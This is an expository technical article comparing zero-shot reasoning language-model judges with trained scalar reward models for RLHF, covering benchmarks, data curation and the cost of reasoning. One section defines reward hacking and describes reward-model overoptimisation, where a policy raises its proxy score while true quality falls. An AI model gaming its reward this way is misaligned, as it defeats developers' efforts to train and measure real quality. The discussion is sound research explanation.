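# Reasoning language models as judges: how well they generalise and what they cost in training

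## Reward models, language-model judges and the training loop

A large language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further to make its answers more useful, accurate or safe. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scorer rates them, and an update makes the highly rated ones more likely. People cannot rate every response in a training run, so a second model does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the second model is usually a *reward model*, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to output a number. The alternative is a *judge*, a language model prompted to evaluate responses and write a verdict. A *reasoning judge* writes a chain of reasoning before the verdict.

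In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (October 2025), Xu, Lu and colleagues claim that reward models generalise poorly to inputs unlike their training data, and that strong reasoning judges generalise better, even without additional training. They add that these judges cost much more to run, which limits their use during training.

### One step of online training

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard pipeline. Developers fine-tune the policy on example responses, train a reward model on preference data, and then start reinforcement learning, which repeats a short cycle.

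1. The training program draws a batch of prompts.
2. The policy writes several responses to each prompt. Each response is a *rollout*.
3. The scorer evaluates the rollouts.
4. The program turns the scores into *advantages*, which express how much better or worse each rollout is than the others for the same prompt.
5. An update to the policy's weights raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of rollouts with a negative one.

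Most versions of the training loop penalise the model for drifting far from the starting model, because, as Ahmadian and colleagues note, text loses coherence when the reward is the only objective.

The cycle is *online* because the rollouts come from the most recently updated policy. They therefore can't be scored in advance, and the next update has to wait for their scores. Xu and colleagues, for instance, used batches of 256 prompts with four rollouts each, or 1,024 new responses at every step.

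### Scalar reward models

To build a reward model, developers typically copy a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) explain in *RewardBench*. The training data are triples of a prompt, a response that a labeller chose and a response that the labeller rejected. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects the numbers to the choices. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses to one prompt, then

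P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the data set, which widens the gap wherever the model ranks a pair wrongly or gets it right by only a small margin.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so their absolute level is arbitrary. Adding any amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes no predicted preference, even if the amount differs from prompt to prompt. Scoring a poem 4.5 in response to one prompt and a proof 3 in response to another therefore does not show that the poem is better.

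In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) give an example of how such a model can fail. They used an openly available reward model to score three answers about Schrödinger's cat. A correct sentence saying that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered its score only to 4.47. A longer version of the false sentence scored highest, at 4.66.

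The *pairwise* variant takes the prompt and both responses as one input and outputs a single number, an estimate of r(a) − r(b). It still writes no text. Because each pair gets its own number, the results need not form a single ranking, and the model can put a above b, b above c and c above a. Xu and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since real preferences need not obey Bradley–Terry. A pairwise model can also give a different answer when the two responses swap places, so they trained theirs on every pair in both orders.

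### Judges

A *zero-shot judge* is a language model that has not been trained on evaluation or preference data for the task, so the prompt must contain everything specific to the task. In their prompt, Xu and colleagues instruct the model to act as an impartial judge and list six criteria: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and safety. The conversation and the two responses follow. The judge ends its output with a label: 1 if the first response is better, 2 if the second is, and 0 only if it cannot tell them apart. A simple pattern match extracts the label.

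This is *pairwise* judging, which Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, call the dominant form. In their notation, the judge takes a question and two responses and outputs a verdict and, optionally, an explanation. In *pointwise* judging, the judge rates one response by itself, for example on a scale from 1 to 5.

Developers can also train a model specifically to judge. They collect comparisons with known correct verdicts, then either train the model to imitate explanations that led a stronger model to the correct verdict or reward it directly for correct verdicts. A reasoning judge trained this way is a *trained reasoning judge*. Xu and colleagues' claim is about judges without this training.

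### Why differences between scores are enough

In this kind of training, a judge that only picks winners is a reasonable substitute for a reward model that outputs numbers, because of how the program computes an advantage. Ahmadian and colleagues recommend REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), in which the advantage of a rollout is its score minus the average score of the other rollouts for the same prompt. Suppose a scorer has given three responses the following (invented) scores.

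| Response | Score | Average of the other two | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C | −2 | 2.5 | −4.5 |

The update makes A more likely, B somewhat more likely and C much less likely. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing in the last column. One can also reach that column without knowing any score at all. A is ahead of B by 1 and ahead of C by 5, and the average of 1 and 5 is 3. In general, with K rollouts,

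advantage of i = (1 / (K − 1)) × the sum, over all other rollouts j, of (r(i) − r(j)).

The average leaves out the rollout's own score so that the baseline does not depend on the response being evaluated. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this keeps the estimated direction of the update unbiased. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular related method, compares each rollout with its group in much the same way.

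A pairwise scorer therefore fits into the loop without extra components. Xu and colleagues counted a win as a difference of +2, a loss as −2 and a tie as 0. If a judge puts A above B and C, and B above C, the advantages are 2, 0 and −2. These values keep the order in the table but lose the information that B was nearly as good as A. Pairwise scoring also requires more judgements, because four rollouts make six pairs.

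### What "generalise" can mean

A scorer generalises if it stays accurate on material unlike its training data. The prompts may be new but of a known type, or they may come from a new domain, such as law for a scorer trained only on mathematics. The prompts may also be familiar while the responses come from a newer model, which writes differently and makes subtler mistakes. When the scorer is used to train a policy, its own scores change the policy, and so change the responses it has to score next.

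Singh and colleagues separated the effect of new questions on judges' accuracy from that of new responses. They trained judges on pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, written by two groups of models: weaker, mostly older ones, which solved 17 to 26% of a set of Olympiad-style mathematics problems, and stronger ones, which solved 42 to 50%. Every judge trained on the weak group's responses was less accurate on the strong group's. Judges trained on strong responses also did worse on weak ones, with one exception, so the drop cannot be explained entirely by strong models making mistakes that are harder to spot. Retraining on strong responses helped every judge, by up to 7.6 percentage points. With the source of the responses held fixed, nearly all judges were less accurate on questions they had not met in training. All the judges were fine-tuned, so the experiment does not show whether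 a zero-shot judge would have lost less accuracy.

Responses are harder to score when the scorer's own judgments have shaped them. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the policy moves further from the text the reward model was trained on, so the reward model has to extrapolate. The movement is also systematic, because each update favours whatever scored well, including responses that scored well by mistake. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy raises its score in this way without improving by the standard the scorer is meant to represent.

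Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in a setting where the truth was known by construction. A large reward model took the place of human labellers and supplied the "gold" score. Smaller reward models learned from its labels, and policies then trained against the smaller ones. The gold score first rose and later fell, even as the policy went on gaining by the smaller model's score. For reinforcement learning their fitted curve was

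gold score = d × (α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its start, and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and beyond that point further training does harm. Larger reward models and more preference data gave better gold scores. These were GPT-3-era models, so the shape of the curve matters more today than the constants. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the experiment as its closest forerunner, and defines overoptimisation strictly as the regime in which a rising proxy reward lowers the true one.

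No fixed set of test responses can show how a scorer holds up under that kind of pressure. It takes a training run.

### The benchmarks and their labels

Most of the accuracy figures in this debate come from four benchmarks: RewardBench, RM-Bench, *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). Each contains prompts with better and worse responses, and measures how often a scorer ranks the better response first.

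| Benchmark | Built by | Size | What the labels rest on |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Lambert and colleagues | 2,985 pairs: chat, hard chat, safety, reasoning | Stronger against weaker model, or high against low rating, for chat; trick instructions for hard chat; proper refusals and proper compliance for safety; correct against faulty code and solutions |
| RM-Bench | Liu and colleagues | 1,327 prompts, nine pairs each: chat, code, mathematics, safety | Planted factual errors that annotators confirmed; unit tests; known answers; proper refusals and proper compliance |
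| JudgeBench | Tan and colleagues | 350 pairs: knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding | Known answers and automatic checks |
| RewardBench 2 | Malik and colleagues | 1,865 prompts, mostly with one good and three bad responses: six domains | Agreement of two language models for factuality; checking programs for precise instructions; majority vote and manual checks for mathematics; rubrics and human checks for safety |

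Liu and colleagues pointed out that where the better response in RewardBench comes from a stronger model, a scorer can succeed by recognising that model's style. For RM-Bench they therefore took the good and the bad response from the same model, GPT-4o, except on the 284 harmful prompts, where an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 wrote the bad one. They produced each response in a concise style, a detailed style, and a detailed style with Markdown formatting. Pairing every good version with every bad one gives nine pairs per prompt. In *hard* pairs the bad response has the more elaborate style, in *easy* pairs the good response does, and in *normal* pairs the styles match. A scorer that always preferred the more elaborate style would get every easy pair right and every hard pair wrong, so a hard score below 50%, which Liu and colleagues found even for a leading reward model, means that style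 often outweighs correctness. The hard subset thus tests for one particular failure, which is relying on a cue that usually accompanies quality when that cue favours the worse response. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses the subsets this way to detect reward models that rely on length or formatting.

JudgeBench also takes both responses in each pair from GPT-4o, and keeps only questions for which that model gave both correct and incorrect answers. *AdaJudge* (2026) lists a further split of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tan and colleagues run each judge twice, swapping the order of the responses, and count contradictory verdicts as wrong. Under this rule, a judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%, while a pointwise reward model with random scores would get 50%, because order cannot affect its scores. The rule is sensible, but it makes the test stricter for judges than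 for pointwise reward models.

Other features of the benchmarks also favour them. All of JudgeBench and two of the four domains in RM-Bench consist largely of questions with checkable answers, where a judge can work out the solution and compare it with the responses. Success on such questions is weak evidence of how well a judge assesses open-ended writing. Many of the prompts also come from older public test sets, which a recent model may have seen in its general training, whether it serves as a judge or as the basis of a reward model. Malik and colleagues tried to avoid this by taking about 70% of their prompts from unreleased conversations with real users. They also warn against choosing a reward model by its benchmark rank alone, because in their training runs results could drop markedly when the reward model and the policy descended from different base models.

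### What the claim compares

The judge in Xu and colleagues' claim is DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Their own pairwise reward model is built on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and trained on 6,766 preference pairs. The two models differ in size, in whether they reason before answering, and in whether they have learned from a narrow set of preferences. Any of these differences could produce a gap in accuracy, and comparing the finished systems does not show which one did.

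A reward model reads the text once and outputs a number, which takes roughly as much compute as generating one token (a word or piece of a word). A reasoning judge often generates more than a thousand tokens, according to Xu and colleagues. In an online loop, the policy's next update can't start until the judge has finished, and because of this delay Xu and colleagues call the direct use of such judges in online RLHF intractable.

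## Benchmark comparisons of zero-shot judges with trained reward models

Xu and colleagues introduce their claim with results from the hard subset of RM-Bench, in which the worse response has the more elaborate style and random guessing scores 50%. Skywork-Reward-8B, one of the leading open reward models of 2024, ranked 46.6% of these pairs correctly, while DeepSeek-R1, used as a zero-shot judge, ranked 78.9% correctly. A chart in their slides also shows Qwen3-8B, a much smaller judge, at 74.4%.

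They then compared R1 with their own pairwise reward model on the whole of both benchmarks. The figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly.

| Category | Pairwise reward model | DeepSeek-R1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: chat | 95.8 | 95.5 | −0.3 |
| RewardBench: hard chat | 73.8 | 85.8 | +12.0 |
| RewardBench: safety | 89.4 | 91.1 | +1.7 |
| RewardBench: reasoning | 90.0 | 96.9 | +6.9 |
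| **RewardBench: average** | 87.3 | 92.3 | +5.0 |
| RM-Bench: chat | 67.1 | 76.8 | +9.7 |
| RM-Bench: mathematics | 59.5 | 95.7 | +36.2 |
| RM-Bench: code | 54.2 | 87.8 | +33.6 |
| RM-Bench: safety | 91.2 | 92.0 | +0.8 |
| **RM-Bench: average** | 68.0 | 88.1 | +20.1 |

Each average gives its four categories equal weight, so mathematics and code account for 87% of R1's lead on RM-Bench. The lead would be about 5 points if only chat and safety were counted. The two systems score almost the same in safety on both benchmarks, and the small reward model is slightly ahead in RewardBench's ordinary chat category.

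The results by style give the claim more support. The reward model's accuracy fell from 87.2% on easy pairs to 44.9% on hard ones, while R1's fell from 94.0% to 78.9%. Elaborate style evidently misleads R1 too, but much less. R1 also led by 19 points on the normal pairs, where the styles match, so its advantage must also come from being better at telling right content from wrong.

It is less clear whether these results show better generalisation. The pairwise model was right on 79.3% of held-out pairs from its own preference data set, lower than its score on the supposedly unfamiliar RewardBench. The two scores aren't really comparable, since people's preferences are noisier than labels based on known answers. But a scorer generalises well if it loses little accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar material, and a zero-shot judge has no familiar material in this sense, so its loss can't be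 measured. Xu and colleagues measured accuracy on two benchmarks outside the reward model's training data. R1 could be more accurate there for several reasons, some of which have little to do with how it judges.

### Does size explain the gap?

Size explains little of the gap on hard pairs, although R1 is far larger than the reward models in this comparison. Qwen3-8B has about as many parameters as Skywork-Reward-8B but scored 27.8 points higher. R1 scored only 4.5 points higher than Qwen3-8B.

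The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge also beat much larger reward models by a wide margin on the hard subset. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for earlier reward models, including 54.0% for INF-ORM, which has 70 billion parameters, and 56.1% for Nemotron, which has 340 billion. The comparison does not separate the effect of using a judge from the effect of the base model, because Qwen3 is a newer family than the models underneath those reward models and may simply be better at the mathematics and code that make up half of the benchmark's average.

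### What more preference data can do

The other obvious handicap is the small training set, since 6,766 pairs cover very little of what a policy might write. Liu, Zeng and colleagues at the Chinese company Skywork AI trained seven reward models on 26 million pairs, nearly four thousand times as many. They trained an experimental eighth on the same pairs plus some they had discarded, with the preferences in the discarded pairs reversed. All eight are ordinary pointwise Bradley–Terry models with at most eight billion parameters. One of the seven starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the base that Xu and colleagues used, which allows an unusually close comparison.

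| Scorer | Preference pairs in training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues' pairwise model (Llama 3.1 8B) | 6,766 | 87.3 | 68.0 | 44.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 26 million | 96.4 | 92.8 | 86.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, zero-shot | none | 92.3 | 88.1 | 78.9 |

The reward model with more data beats R1 in every column. The two reward models differ in format (pairwise against pointwise) and training settings, but these differences probably matter less than the data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared older 27-billion-parameter reward models built on the same base model and found that variants with modified loss functions did no better on average than the original.

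The improvement did not come from the number of pairs alone. The pairs came from more than 40 public sources, and many of the original labels were poor. The curation had two stages.

In the first, annotators checked pairs under a strict protocol. They could use search engines and language models and run code, but had to make the final decision themselves. The developers then tested the current reward model on these verified pairs and searched the unverified pool for similar ones. To target the model's weak spots, they retrieved eight new pairs for each pair it ranked wrongly, and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, for each pair it ranked correctly with probability p, which gives four at 60% confidence and one at 95%. Several language models labelled the new pairs by vote, with similar human-verified examples in their prompts. Eight rounds yielded about a million pairs.

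The second stage used no human labour. Each pair's label had to match the judgement of a separate reward model trained only on human-verified pairs, and also that of either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage.

Experiments on parts of this pipeline show how much the checking contributed. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model. In the first round, filtering by language models without human guidance raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. In an early run, a model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs outperformed the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. That training set was about 43 times the size of the one Xu and colleagues used, but only about 1% of the 26 million pairs.

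Reward models generalise poorly when they have little or badly labelled data, but this isn't true of the type as a whole. One can reply that training on 26 million pairs from 40 sources leaves less that is unfamiliar to the model, rather than making it generalise better. That seems right to me as a point about what "generalise" means, but the distinction only matters to a developer once the policy writes something outside the range the data covers. The two methods are also less separate than the comparison suggests, because language-model judges labelled much of the data, so the reward model learned partly from judges before any policy training began.

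The 92.8% also calls for caution. The version based on Qwen3-8B, trained on the same 26 million pairs, scored only 82.6% on RM-Bench and 70.1% on the hard subset. That is 4.3 points below what Xu and colleagues report for Qwen3-8B as a judge without any such training. The two results come from different teams, so a gap of this size means little, but it hardly suggests that training on a large preference set always beats zero-shot judging. Hard-subset accuracy rose by 2 points between the Qwen versions with four and eight billion parameters, but by 19 points between the Llama versions with three and eight billion. Differences in the data can't explain this, because all of these models trained on the same pairs. The experimental eighth model, which starts from the same Llama base as the 92.8% one, did better still, with 96.0% on RM-Bench and 93.5% on the hard subset. The 92.8% is therefore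 probably not due to chance in a single training run, but both high scores come from the same base model. None of the other six models scored above 82.6% on RM-Bench.

### Labels that reward solving the problem

R1's lead was largest in mathematics and code, where answers can be checked. If the lead depends on checkable answers, it should shrink in other domains. RewardBench 2 allows a rough test because it separates checkable domains from the rest. In the following scores from Liu, Zeng and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are general models acting as judges, and the other two are scalar reward models.

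| Domain | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4 | INF-ORM 70B | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 65.7 | 82.7 | 74.1 | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 55.3 | 41.9 | 41.9 | 66.2 |
| Mathematics | 81.1 | 74.9 | 69.9 | 77.6 |
| Safety | 90.9 | 89.5 | 96.4 | 96.7 |
| Focus (staying on the question) | 86.7 | 86.2 | 90.3 | 98.4 |
| Ties (several equally good answers) | 83.4 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 81.2 |
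| **Average** | 77.2 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 84.1 |

Both judges beat the older reward model, INF-ORM, in mathematics, and Gemini also beats it on precise instructions. Both judges trail it in safety, focus and ties, and the averages are almost equal. These judges aren't R1, but we would expect this pattern if zero-shot judges gain mostly from being able to solve the problem.

The evidence from human preferences is slightly more favourable to judges. PPE Preference, one of the test sets that Liu, Zeng and colleagues used, takes its labels from choices people made. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with those choices about 67% of the time, compared with 59 to 64% for the eight older reward models. The judges therefore had a small advantage even where nothing could be looked up or calculated, although neither was a dedicated reasoning model. Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model, reached 77.3%.

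JudgeBench complicates the picture further. Since its labels rest entirely on correctness, it ought to suit reasoning judges throughout. By category, however, Liu, Zeng and colleagues give these scores:

| JudgeBench category | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini, high effort | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 59.1 | 67.5 | 76.6 |
| Reasoning | 82.7 | 89.8 | 75.5 |
| Mathematics | 80.4 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
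| Coding | 92.9 | 100 | 78.6 |
| **Average** | 78.8 | 86.2 | 80.0 |

The two reasoning models are well ahead of the reward model in coding and reasoning, but well behind it on knowledge. Their weakness on knowledge is understandable, since a long chain of thought can't supply a fact that the judge doesn't have. The reward model's strength there is harder to explain, because with eight billion parameters it surely stores fewer facts than R1. It may have learned to recognise signs of error in the responses, which were all written by GPT-4o, or its enormous training set may have contained similar questions.

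That second possibility is contamination, which Pan and colleagues count among the main weaknesses of current reasoning benchmarks. A reward model's base model may have been trained on benchmark material, and its preference pairs may also include a benchmark prompt with the correct ranking attached. None of the scores so far can rule out contamination for either kind of scorer.

### Scores in 2026

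Judges have improved since R1. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer Alibaba models as zero-shot judges in June 2026 and compared their results with published figures for other scorers.

| Scorer | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
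| Qwen3.5-27B as a judge | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B as a judge | 79.0 | 82.2 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 64.9 | 73.1 | 59.8 |

The best scalar reward model in the table leads the best zero-shot judge by 3 points on RewardBench 2 and on RM-Bench, and trails it by less than a point on JudgeBench. Skywork's experimental eighth model, which is not in the table, beat that judge on all three benchmarks, scoring 86.5%, 96.0% and 83.4% respectively. Scores differ much more within each kind of model than between the best of each kind, and the bigger Qwen judge scores lower than the smaller one on all three benchmarks. Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Alibaba, did not include the strongest commercial models in this table, so better zero-shot judges may well exist.

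The JudgeBench figures need an adjustment because the rule that a verdict must be right in both orders in effect applies only to judges. Qwen3.5-27B got 80.8% of pairs right in both orders and the other 19.2% right in one order at most, so its average accuracy in a single order is between 80.8% and 90.4%. On that measure, it leads the best reward model in the table by between 1 and 10 points, and it may be ahead of the experimental one too. With only 350 pairs, each score has a sampling error of about 4 points either way, so a lead of 1 point would be indistinguishable from a tie.

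A zero-shot judge's score also depends on its prompt. When Chen and colleagues pasted general evaluation material, such as rubrics and checklists, into the prompt for Qwen3.5-27B, its average over the three benchmarks fell from 83.9% to 81.0%. When they let the model consult the material step by step, as needed, the average rose to 86.2%, slightly above the 85.6% of the best reward model in the table. The model's weights were the same each time, so differences of 2 or 3 points between a judge and a reward model can result from prompt design.

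The choice of baseline matters even more. Several 2026 papers compare new text-writing evaluators with scalar reward models, but mostly ones from 2024. *RightDiff* (2026) includes ArmoRM and InternLM2-7B-Reward among its baselines, *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) adds Skywork's older 27-billion-parameter model, and *CAMEL* (2026) uses a similar list. ArmoRM averages 67.4% on the seven benchmarks of Liu, Zeng and colleagues, while Skywork-Reward-V2 averages 85.8%. A new method can therefore beat ArmoRM by a wide margin and still be worse than Skywork-Reward-V2. The same objection applies to the 46.6% that Xu and colleagues cite at the start of their argument.

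Some papers also question the benchmarks. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that RewardBench is close to saturation and favours reward models trained on preferences generated by GPT-4. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that gains from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench did not reliably carry over to newer tests. R1's 5-point lead on RewardBench is therefore weak evidence that it is a better judge in general. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) cites work that questions whether accuracy on narrow, fixed data sets tracks either generalisation or success in training a policy.

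A benchmark released after the reward model was finished is a better test. In IF-RewardBench, from 2026, scorers rank several responses by how well they follow explicit instructions. The metric is Kendall's correlation, the share of response pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 0 corresponds to guessing and 1 to a perfect ranking. Chen and colleagues took most of the following results from the benchmark's developers and ran Qwen3.5-27B themselves. The last column converts each correlation into a share of correctly ordered pairs, ignoring ties.

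| Scorer | Kendall's correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash as a judge | 0.513 | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini as a judge | 0.456 | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-27B as a judge | 0.411 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 as a judge | 0.288 | 64% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.133 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-72B as a judge | 0.048 | 52% |

Skywork-Reward-V2 matched Qwen3.5-27B on the older benchmarks, but here it is 14 points behind and not far above chance. It had the best score in the RewardBench 2 table above on precise instructions, a closely related skill, but that strength did not carry over. This result supports Xu and colleagues' claim better than their own figures do, because the judge beats a reward model trained on plenty of good data.

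This support is inconclusive because a judge can again check explicit instructions one by one, and the judge is more than three times the size of the reward model. Qwen2.5-72B, an older model than the others, also did worse than the scalar reward model, which shows that prompting a large model to judge isn't enough. Two 32-billion-parameter models specially trained to reason about responses did little better, scoring 0.072 and 0.052. The leading judges' advantage over the reward model seems to come from recent progress in general models.

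### Newer responses and new questions

IF-RewardBench changes the questions and the responses at the same time. Singh and colleagues separated these two changes, but their experiment included no scalar reward models. An appendix gives their judges' accuracy before fine-tuning, which allows a comparison of fine-tuned with zero-shot judges.

On the DeepScaleR mathematics problems, each judge trained on 70,000 comparisons. On MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, each trained on 10,000. The sets of older and newer models' responses used the same questions, so a change in question difficulty could not be mistaken for an effect of the responses. No judge trained on responses from its own base model. Each test set held 2,500 pairs. As on JudgeBench, a judge had to be right about a pair in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

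GPT-4o wrote the explanations used to train the judges. Some judges learned to imitate the explanations that reached the right verdict. Others learned through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a correct explanation more probable relative to an incorrect one. A third set used both methods and had the highest accuracy on older models' responses. The table shows how judges trained with both methods, on older models' responses only, performed on new mathematics questions.

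| Base model | Zero-shot: older responses | Zero-shot: newer responses | Fine-tuned: older responses | Fine-tuned: newer responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8 | 27.8 | 58.5 | 55.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 33.8 | 29.1 | 56.7 | 53.3 |
| Mistral 24B | 40.8 | 38.0 | 71.4 | 65.2 |

Across all three training methods, the fine-tuned judges lost between 0.9 and 6.2 points on newer models' responses, with an average loss of 3.6, compared with 3.5 for the untrained judges. The newer responses were harder for both groups to judge, and fine-tuning on older models' responses barely worsened the drop. On MMLU-Pro the losses were smaller, about 1 point for fine-tuned judges and 1.4 for untrained ones.

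Fine-tuned judges were up to 10.2 points less accurate on unseen mathematics questions than on fresh responses to their training questions. The accuracy of the untrained models, for which all the questions were equally new, changed by less than 2 points, which confirms that the unseen questions weren't much harder. Zero-shot judges therefore do lose less accuracy on new questions. But the fine-tuned judge with the largest drop, based on Mistral 24B, was still right 71.1% of the time on the unseen questions, against 38.0% for the same model without training.

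This doesn't fit well with any general rule that untrained judges handle unfamiliar material better. A scorer can lose a good deal of accuracy on new material and still be the better choice. However, the untrained models here are weak, and some were so close to the 25% floor that their accuracy could hardly fall further. We don't yet know how the same change in the responses would affect a strong reasoning judge.

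Fine-tuned judges need updating as policies improve. Retraining from scratch on newer responses, with DPO, raised accuracy on those responses by 7.0 points for Llama, 4.3 for Ministral and 4.4 for Mistral. Singh and colleagues describe further training of the existing judge on newer responses as cheaper and nearly as good, but according to the accuracies in their appendix, it gained only 3.3 points for Llama, nothing for Ministral and 0.7 for Mistral.

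## The same model judging with and without reasoning

A hybrid model can be tested as a judge with and without reasoning, using the same weights. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for instance, can write a long chain of thought before answering or skip it. This is a cleaner test of what reasoning adds than comparing DeepSeek-R1 with a small reward model, because those two also differ in size.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, tested three Qwen3 models as zero-shot judges, with reasoning on and off, on about 5,400 pairs from JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Both prompts told the judge to compare the responses, explain itself and then give a verdict. They were almost identical, except that the non-reasoning prompt asked for a short explanation. Because the judge still writes this explanation before its verdict with reasoning off, the experiment measures what long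 reasoning adds to it.

| Model | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | Gain | Tokens, relative to reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.04 | 78.35 | +8.31 | 19.1 times |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.96 | 86.50 | +4.54 | 6.3 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.20 | 87.86 | +5.66 | 6.4 times |

The token ratios come from a variant in which the model could skip reasoning. It reasoned for more than 99% of pairs, so the ratios should be close to those for a model that always reasons.

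Reasoning removed between 25 and 32% of the errors at every model size. Without reasoning, the 8B model was hardly better than the 4B one. The 4B model with reasoning beat the 8B model without it by more than 4 points. But reasoning didn't make up for a lack of basic ability, since the 1.7B model with reasoning still scored below the 4B model without it.

Zhang and colleagues also compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The gain was larger, from 67.3% to 79.9%, and the DeepSeek-trained version used about four times as many tokens. But the two models have different weights, so some of the gain may come from the additional training.

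Commercial models are harder to test this way. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash Preview still reasons a little at its lowest setting, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview lacks that setting. Most of the controlled evidence therefore comes from small open models, and the gain from reasoning could be quite different for a frontier judge.

### Which tasks gain

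Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning brought the largest gains for the extra computation in mathematics and coding. It helped little on safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes lowered accuracy on them. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives exact figures by category for smaller Qwen3 models on RewardBench, with every pair shown to the judge in both orders. The last column repeats the scores of Xu and colleagues' pairwise reward model.

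| RewardBench category | Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | Gain | Pairwise reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1 | 96.1 | +1.0 | 95.8 |
| Hard chat | 60.1 | 78.8 | +18.7 | 73.8 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 87.7 | +3.5 | 89.4 |
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 77.1 | 96.1 | +19.0 | 90.0 |

Without reasoning, the zero-shot judge scores below the reward model in every category, although the reward model had little training data. With reasoning, the judge scores higher than the reward model in every category except safety. The scores come from different teams, so the small differences in chat and safety mean little. The changes in the other two categories are large enough to suggest that this judge needs reasoning to compete with even a modest reward model.

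The gain in hard chat also shows that reasoning helps outside mathematics and code. The more attractive response in a hard-chat pair may answer a slightly different request. A judge can catch that by checking the response against the instruction, again step by step.

A very small model benefits from reasoning in fewer categories. Qwen3-0.6B gained 19 points in chat and in the reasoning category but stayed below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, in hard chat and safety.

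Reasoning also uses more compute, so the gain might come from the extra compute alone. Jayarao and colleagues tried several other ways to improve the non-reasoning judge. The averages below are for Qwen3-4B across the four categories.

| Method | Average accuracy | Gain | Compute, relative to the plain judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge, reasoning off | 79.1 | – | 1.0 |
| Combining repeated verdicts | 80.0 | +0.9 | 3.0 |
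| Seven worked examples in the prompt | 83.6 | +4.5 | 8.2 |
| A rubric for each type of task | 84.0 | +4.9 | 1.3 |
| A reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3 | +6.2 | 1.4 |
| Reasoning on | 89.7 | +10.5 | 1.8 |

Combining repeated verdicts used more compute than reasoning but barely helped, so how the judge uses the extra compute evidently matters. The likely reason is that a judge that has not worked out the answer tends to repeat its mistake.

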